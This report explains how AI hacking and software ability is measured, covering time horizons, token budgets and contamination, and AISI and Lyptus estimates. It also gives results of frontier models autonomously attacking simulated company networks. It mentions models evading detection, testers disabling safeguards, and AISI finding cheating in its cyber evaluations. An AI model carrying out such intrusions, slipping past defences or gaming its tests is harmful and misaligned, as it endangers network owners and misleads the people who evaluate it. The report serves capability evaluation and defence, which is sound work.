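# AI performance in cybersecurity and software work, and how soon it could exceed human experts

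## What overtaking experts could mean and how it is measured

A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Computer code and the commands that operate a computer are also text, so a model that writes well enough can also program and, in principle, break into computer systems. AI systems now find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, break into simulated company networks and finish programming tasks that take people days. It is harder to say whether they have overtaken human experts, partly because people mean different things by "overtaken" and partly because every test covers only part of a profession.

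### The work, and the flaws in software

Writing code is only part of software work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need, design the pieces of a system, plan how they will fit together and document the result for whoever maintains it later. Some developers leave the coding to programmers. Software engineers take the widest view and plan a project's scope and order of work, while testers look for defects. Most of this work happens in teams.

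Security researchers look for ways to make software or networks do things their owners never intended, usually so that someone can fix the weakness. Penetration testers do this for clients who have agreed to have their systems attacked. The *Penetration Testers* entry in O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 22 core tasks with an importance score for each. Documenting the findings scores highest, at 96, just ahead of identifying the weaknesses, at 94. Trying to gain access to networks, applications or computers scores 84. Discussing solutions with technical teams or management scores 76, and assessing the physical security of equipment scores 72.

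These people search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what the software should not allow. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that helps researchers and software makers deal with newly found flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one. A programming mistake, a careless setting or an unexpected interaction between two systems can cause a vulnerability. The harm ranges from a stranger reading private data to physical injury. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists well over a dozen official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and many of them include weak procedures as well as weak software.

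An exploit is a working program or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, much as a reliable method for opening a door might use a lock that does not quite catch. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* adds that an exploit can be harmless and merely demonstrate that the flaw exists. Test results can obscure an intermediate stage, the proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which in its browser tests meant an input that crashes the faulty program on demand, from an exploit that takes control. An automatic check accepted a crash only if it occurred in the program before the repair and not after. An exploit had to read a randomised secret from a file that the program should never have been able to reach. A model that has "reproduced" a vulnerability may have produced only a proof of concept.

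A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists yet; NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers hardware. Xiao and colleagues contrast zero-days with N-days, which are public flaws with a fix that some devices have not installed. N-days do plenty of damage, and they are easier to exploit in one respect, because comparing the old and new versions of the software shows where the flaw was. A test on N-days therefore measures mainly the ability to build an exploit, while a test on zero-days also measures the ability to find the flaw.

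### Agents and the tests they sit

Earlier tests asked a model one question and marked the answer. Security and software work takes many steps, so most of the relevant tests now involve agents. Scholars have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) builds on a proposal with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents by their ability to plan and adapt with little or no human oversight. For hacking and coding tests, it is enough to define an agent as a language model that acts in many steps with tools such as a command line, a window for typing instructions to a computer.

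On its own, the model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, sends it the task and a description of the tools. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a test machine and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model outputs that the work is finished or reaches a limit. A test of "an agent" is therefore a test of the model and scaffold together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, the research non-profit METR ran five models on the same tasks in both its old and its new testing software, and two of them scored significantly better in the old software.

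The limit is often a token budget, the amount of text that a model may read and write on one attempt. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than an English word. Xiao and colleagues allowed three million tokens per attempt. Computing costs rise with the amount of text, so the budget also roughly limits how much money is spent on each attempt. A model that fails under a small budget might succeed under a larger one.

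An agent's measured success also depends on how many attempts it gets and whether all of them must succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which is the figure that would matter to an attacker who can easily retry. A company that lets the agent alter its live software would care more about the chance that all three attempts succeed, which is 0.75³, or about 42%.

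A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. Coding benchmarks are often scored automatically by checking whether the program runs and passes its checks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of it, and it then no longer separates them. Anthropic suggests keeping saturated benchmarks to detect when abilities have stopped working, which is reasonable, but they can no longer show how fast models are improving. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises first suspecting a fault in the task.

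A high score can also mean that the answers were available. Contamination, in the plain sense, is the presence of test answers in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key. They distinguish five routes by which answers can reach a model:

- The test itself leaked into the training text. Keeping the test private closes this route and, they argue, none of the others.
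- The test stayed private, but its authors wrote it from public documents that the training text included. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity as a field where this is endemic, since experts have to document the truth publicly before anyone can build a test on it.
- The developer trained the model after the event that the test asks it to predict.
- The questions are new but follow a familiar template, and the model fails once someone renames the characters or changes the numbers.
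- The agent comes across the answer during the test, for instance in a project's saved history, where the eventual repair is sitting.

A score thus depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget, the choice of tasks and contamination, but most publications give only the model and the score. Of the company documents and research papers that Angulo and colleagues audited, 13% stated the budget and related effort. Their outside coders agreed poorly on how to classify the documents, so the exact share is uncertain, but only a large error would make the result reassuring.

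Comparing AI with human experts requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which concerns AI with general human-like ability, sets a demanding standard for this baseline, under which people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a comparison with people in general, but it would be a nearly worthless baseline for finding flaws in a web browser, because most adults would score zero and any competent program would look superhuman. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had, and to name the field of expertise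 wherever the word "expert" appears. The same details matter when the baseline comes from hackers or programmers.

### Five meanings of "overtaking"

Someone who writes that AI has overtaken the experts may mean any of the following:

- it does better than the median professional, who has half the profession above and half below;
- it does better than the best professional;
- it does the work more cheaply, at a quality that the buyer accepts;
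- it does every task in an occupation;
- it does the tasks of every occupation.

These claims could come true in different orders. A machine can be cheaper than people but worse than nearly all of them, or better than all of them but too expensive to use. The claims about whole occupations also need to specify a level of skill, because "does every task" could mean as well as a beginner or as well as the best person alive.

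In a hypothetical test, a retailer plants 20 vulnerabilities in a copy of its online shop and pays 51 penetration testers to look for them, each working alone for 40 hours. The median tester finds 8 and the best finds 17. An AI system called Probe finds 12, so it has overtaken the median professional but is well short of the best.

Probe initially costs more per find than the human testers. If the testers earn $64.44 an hour, the median that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives for software developers and testers, forty hours cost $2,578 in wages, or $322 for each of the median tester's 8 finds. Probe uses $6,000 of computing, and a person on the same wage spends ten hours throwing out its false alarms, for a total of $6,644, or $554 per find. If the price of computing fell by 90%, the total would drop to $1,244, or $104 per find, making Probe the cheaper option with no improvement in its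 skill. An even weaker system, one that finds 5 of the 20 for $20, would fail every comparison of skill but still be a bargain for someone who wants a rough check of ten thousand websites.

Probe cannot do a penetration tester's whole job, though. It attacks software, but O*NET's 22 core tasks for the occupation also include discussing fixes with management and checking whether outsiders could physically reach the servers. Probe also does nothing outside this occupation, while the bureau's wage survey covers more than 800. But if searching for flaws fills most of a penetration tester's week, a system that does only that could remove much of the paid work even if it never passes the "every task" test.

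### The time horizon

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and 60% on an easy test cannot be compared directly with 40% on a hard one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, proposed human working time as a common unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

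To find it, testers first pay skilled people to do each task and time them. They average the successful times with the geometric mean, which suits quantities that range from seconds to days (one hour and four hours average to two hours, not two and a half). Where usable timings are missing they fall back on estimates. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every agent the testers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

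P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. Four hours is one hour doubled twice, so log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2. When t equals h, the difference between their logarithms is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β. This is why h is called the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

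*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes the same curve in a simpler form. The natural logarithm of the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equals α − β log₂ t. Setting α equal to β log₂ h gives back the formula above. The main assumption, which is easier to see in this form, is that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds by the same factor, exp(−β), whether the task grows from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian find that this does not hold at every task length.

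For example, if h is 4 hours and β is 0.7, each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds of success, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.497.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about one hour. An 80% chance means odds of 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings below the 50% horizon, and 4 hours divided by 2 to the power 1.98 is 1.01 hours. With a steeper curve, β = 1.4, the 80% horizon would be two hours and the 50% horizon would stay the same. The invented β of 0.7 is fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For anyone who needs near-certainty, the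 same curve puts this four-hour agent's 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people four hours in twenty minutes, or run overnight on a ten-minute task and fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining many short tasks does not make a longer one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them.

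An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's apparent unreliability is therefore partly a consistent difference between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot.

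To estimate the speed of progress, researchers plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and calculate the doubling time, which is how many months the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, a four-hour horizon would become 32 hours in 21 months. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in fitting each agent's curve, so the formula does not force horizons to grow exponentially.

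An AI agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes half the time, which is different from the point where it matches an expert. The human times come only from people who succeeded, and on the longer tasks in the original study just over half of attempts did (286 of 558), so an agent at its 50% horizon may be doing no worse than the people METR hired. Those people also started each task without prior context. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a measure that compares AI with people directly. His "1-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the same task. Kwa and colleagues also use one month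 as a milestone but distinguish their measure from Ngo's, since a one-month horizon on software tasks requires the AI to succeed half the time, without having to outperform people.

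## Estimates of the longest hacking tasks AI can complete

METR designed the time horizon for software work, but the method works on any set of tasks with known human completion times. Two organisations have applied it to hacking: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, and Lyptus Research, an independent AI safety research group. By early 2026, both estimated that the time horizon of recent models was doubling in under six months. Both also found that a model's horizon can grow several-fold when the tester pays for more computing, so a single figure such as "three hours" is easy to misread.

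### AISI's tasks and human timings

AISI calculates its horizons from self-contained tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, typically to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI had 96 of these tasks in July 2026, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

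These tasks require only some of the skills needed for a real attack. AISI tests longer attacks separately on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In May 2026 it had only two ranges and left them out of its horizon estimates.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses measured expert completion times for just over a third of its tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. If every estimate were twice too long, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay about the same. If experts overestimated only the long tasks, the newest models' lead over older ones would be exaggerated, and the doubling time would come out too short. The doubling time is vulnerable to this second error because AISI has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks.

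AISI mainly reports the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. With that budget, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, has a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in AISI's collection.

### Faster doubling, then too few hard tasks

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the following month, presents as an upper bound. The 50% horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, this time for the 80% horizon and for models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step before answering. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

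AISI describes the drop from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, and it probably was one, but some of the drop could come from differences in the data behind the two estimates. The December report covers progress from early 2023 and relies on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take. The later figure starts in late 2024, and AISI's account of it includes measured times.

The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend on any one model. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is still fairly wide, equivalent to growth of about 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. The check also cannot reveal problems with the tasks or the human completion times, because every recalculation used the same ones. AISI gets a similar 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which is some reassurance.

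Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were then well above the trend. AISI could not say how far above, because it had too few difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

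Researchers estimate a time horizon from the range of task lengths over which an agent goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. If the agent hardly ever fails on the longest tasks, a curve with a very long horizon can fit the results almost as well as one with a moderate horizon. AISI therefore put very large upper error bars on its published estimates for the two models, and wrote that it was unclear whether the models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

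Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the jump without using time horizons. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI's curve fitting is therefore unlikely to have created the jump, although the evidence is not fully independent because the index includes AISI's own test scores.

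AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 also included a reverse-engineering task that takes an expert about 12 hours. The model finished it in about 10 minutes, roughly 70 times faster. This shows how large an agent's speed advantage can be on a task it can do. It is poor evidence about hacking in general, because one task isn't enough to estimate a success rate and people tend to pick out the most impressive example. Reverse engineering may also suit language models unusually well, since it involves reading and keeping track of a lot of unfamiliar code.

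The same model was much less reliable on AISI's hardest category. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5's average success rate on expert-level tasks as 71.4%, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Since GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, at least some of its expert-level failures were probably on tasks that take experts less than eight hours. The time a task takes humans had therefore become a weak guide to whether the newest models would fail at it.

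### How a token cap changes the result

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens is low compared with the up to 100 million it allows on its cyber ranges. AISI keeps the low cap so that every model, old or new, gets the same allowance, and so that the best models still fail often enough for it to calculate a time horizon. It found that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate one.

AISI and the security firm Irregular measured how much capability such caps hide. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool for keeping track of their earlier work. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains became steadily more expensive.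 Even so, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

More spending can still be wasteful. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that can no longer succeed.

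A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) compared how long tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task typically needs millions. There are large exceptions, including tasks of eight hours or more that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished within 2.5 million tokens. A less efficient agent, though, may fail a long task only because it runs out of tokens.

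The same work contains AISI's first horizon estimates after May 2026. The best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure exceeds the longest task AISI had in May, so unless AISI has added longer ones, it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. AISI also used a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme curves, so it can produce an estimate even when failures are rare. The hacking data come from models released by April 2026, so the estimates do not cover later systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

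The cap allows a fair comparison of what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, but it also understates how fast their full ability is growing, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens were still doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon at 50 million would be doubling about every 2.9 months.

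Comparisons between individual models may be more reliable. AISI matched two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed most like them on its self-contained tasks. The closed models were released four and five months earlier, and the matches were the same at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million.

One remedy is to publish results at many budgets, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. METR (2026) considers a single score adequate when a larger budget barely changes it, which is clearly not the case for hacking. A larger budget does not solve the problem of cheating, however. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an agent may sometimes reach the answer without using the skill the task was meant to test.

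### The Lyptus Research study

The Lyptus study grew out of a small pilot by the researcher Sean Peters, who estimated in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters acknowledged that each model had one attempt per task, that the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and that all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. For the full study, Lyptus used seven benchmarks, including two built on vulnerabilities in real software, and ten security professionals helped set the human times for 291 tasks.

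Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, that Lyptus found that the 50% horizons of leading models have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models since 2024. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 4.3-fold growth per year. The study's two newest leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, at 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

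Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is reasonably close to AISI's 4.7. The agreement is some evidence for both estimates because the two groups used different tasks and different human timings. But unlike AISI, whose tasks are private, Lyptus relied largely on public benchmarks, so contamination could exaggerate the progress of newer models in its results.

Long tasks in the Lyptus data also tend to differ in kind from short ones. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, lists how long people take on each benchmark. Two benchmarks require terminal commands and take people between five seconds and 18 minutes, while the tasks based on real software flaws all take more than two hours. A model that became better at handling real software would therefore gain a longer horizon even if it were no better at sustaining long work.

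Lyptus also published a second, much longer horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI's estimates show a similar effect:

| Source | Model | Success rate | Horizon at the smaller budget | Horizon at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
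| AISI | One recent leading model | 80% | About 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | About 4 hours (50 million) |
| AISI | Best models, mid-2026 | 80% | About 2 hours (2.5 million) | About 14 hours (50 million) |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

The token budget could explain most of the gap between the two Lyptus figures. In AISI's data, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times longer, or about 1.5 to 1.6 times longer for each doubling of the budget. At that rate, five times as many tokens would lengthen a 3.1-hour horizon to between eight and nine hours.

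Some of the increase may also come from how Lyptus ran the test. According to the unsigned summary, it used the larger budget only on tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had already failed. Keeping the earlier successes and retrying only the failures would raise the score even with no extra tokens. If the two attempts were independent and the curve had the slope of 0.7 used in the earlier example, a second attempt alone would lengthen the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.4 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time.

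The longest task in any of the seven benchmarks takes people 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon, like AISI's 14 hours, is longer than any task the models attempted. The 3.1-hour figure is better supported, but it measures only what GPT-5.3 Codex could do with two million tokens.

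## Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI bases its time horizons on self-contained tasks, but an attack on a company requires a long chain of steps. The attacker has to find the machines on the network, take over one of them, use what is on it to reach the next, and recover when something fails. Small failure rates compound over such a chain. An agent that had a 96% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and could not retry would complete all of them only 27% of the time.

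Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI turned to cyber ranges because hacking-competition tasks were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring real attackers face. AISI's later ranges are much more complex, but none with published results has human defenders.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. On both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it can break in from outside.

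*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed in The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Cooling Tower was harder for all of them. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third.

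Larger token budgets also helped. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of completed steps, and the researchers saw no levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million took models up to 59% further. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only money. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85.

Buying more tokens would still have been a poor way to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If every further tenfold increase also added six steps, the remaining 16 would take nearly 400 times as many tokens and cost over $30,000 per run. The true cost would probably be higher, because the later steps are harder.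 The best run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 steps, which the researchers equated to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes per step on those 22 and 48 minutes per step on the last ten.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, using the same budget of 100 million tokens. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 might not have finished even with hundreds of times as many tokens.

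AISI published a second set of results in May after testing a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap of this size or larger would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive because no model had completed that range before. But the first checkpoint's failure there is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

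In April, AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, up from 14 hours in the seven-model comparison. The difference between the two estimates gives some idea of how rough they are. They are good enough to conclude that Mythos Preview could sometimes do a few days' worth of expert work, but not to compare its speed or reliability with an expert's.

The network was also an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

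### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organisations on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. They followed many of the practices recommended to real companies, including threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed).

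Zero Energy also had no planted route. The builders of The Last Ones arranged vulnerabilities in a sequence, so a solution was certain to exist. Any route through Zero Energy had to come from something its designers and reviewers had missed. A written solution could not have leaked into a model's training data, because nobody had written one.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. The figures for time and cost come from Constantin.

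| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headlines about "five hours" describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical run took nearly three times as long. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both used $10 to $11 of computing per hour, so the newer model was cheaper almost entirely because it was faster. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

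Twelve successes in a row leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak about 5% of the time. The real rate could be that low, though it is probably higher. It is more uncertain what share of similarly hardened networks the Astra models could beat. All 23 successful runs were against Zero Energy, so they only show that the models can reliably beat that network. If its designers happened to leave one serious mistake, the models could have exploited it in every run.

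According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI was particularly struck that both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. Experienced penetration testers do the same when standard tools fail, so this behaviour is better evidence of expert-level skill than the success count alone. However, the evidence is the evaluators' description of what the models did, so it cannot be compared with a human score.

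GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. The change from no successes to complete success within a few months may partly reflect long chains magnifying small differences in skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. An agent that succeeded at 94% of steps would finish a 32-step chain only about 14% of the time, while one that never failed a step would always finish.

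AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

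The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers probably defined "hardened" differently, and Zero Energy, though carefully designed, had nobody guarding it.

### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to make its public models refuse or limit help with hacking. This was the right choice for comparing a model's skill with an expert's, because a refusal does not measure ability, but it means the success rates do not apply to someone using the public version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. The results are most relevant to what those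 professionals, or an attacker who got around the safeguards, could do.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold, for instance through a deceptive email. Models also started inside the network in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so the results can still be compared with those. The error also cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three had the extra access. Because of the error, however, the result does not show that a model could break into such a network from outside.

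The absence of defenders is much more serious. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched for or responded to the attack. A noisy attack that would have alerted a real company within minutes could therefore have counted as a complete success.

Some evidence suggests that today's models would leave signs that defenders could detect. Irregular also tested evasion, or avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was far better at completing attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested AI systems on several ranges that included defensive software. The systems could sometimes alter their attacks to get past it, but they left warning signs, struggled with long chains of steps, and varied a lot from run to run. The Astra models have since handled long chains of steps consistently,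 at least on Zero Energy. AISI's test could not show whether they still leave warning signs.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC does think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. It expects that such attacks would usually be detectable, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

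Other conditions made the test harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. The network was smaller than most company networks, which made it quicker to explore but gave attackers fewer ways in. It also had no cloud systems or real users. Real users would give an attacker people to deceive and everyday activity to hide in, but they might also notice something odd. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of the models' abilities in general but not of their performance against defended companies, where they might do worse.

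### What a test of defended companies would need

The most important addition would be a security team that can disconnect machines, cancel passwords and shut the intruder out. Testers would then count how often the model reached its goal before the team stopped it. Speed would matter a great deal in such a test. The median attack took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time, and even the fastest run took more than five hours. But a company that checks its alarms once a day would often be too late.

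AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring, real-time responses to attacks, and software that looks for suspicious behaviour on individual machines. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, also recommends tests with active defenders. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so it will test the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards.

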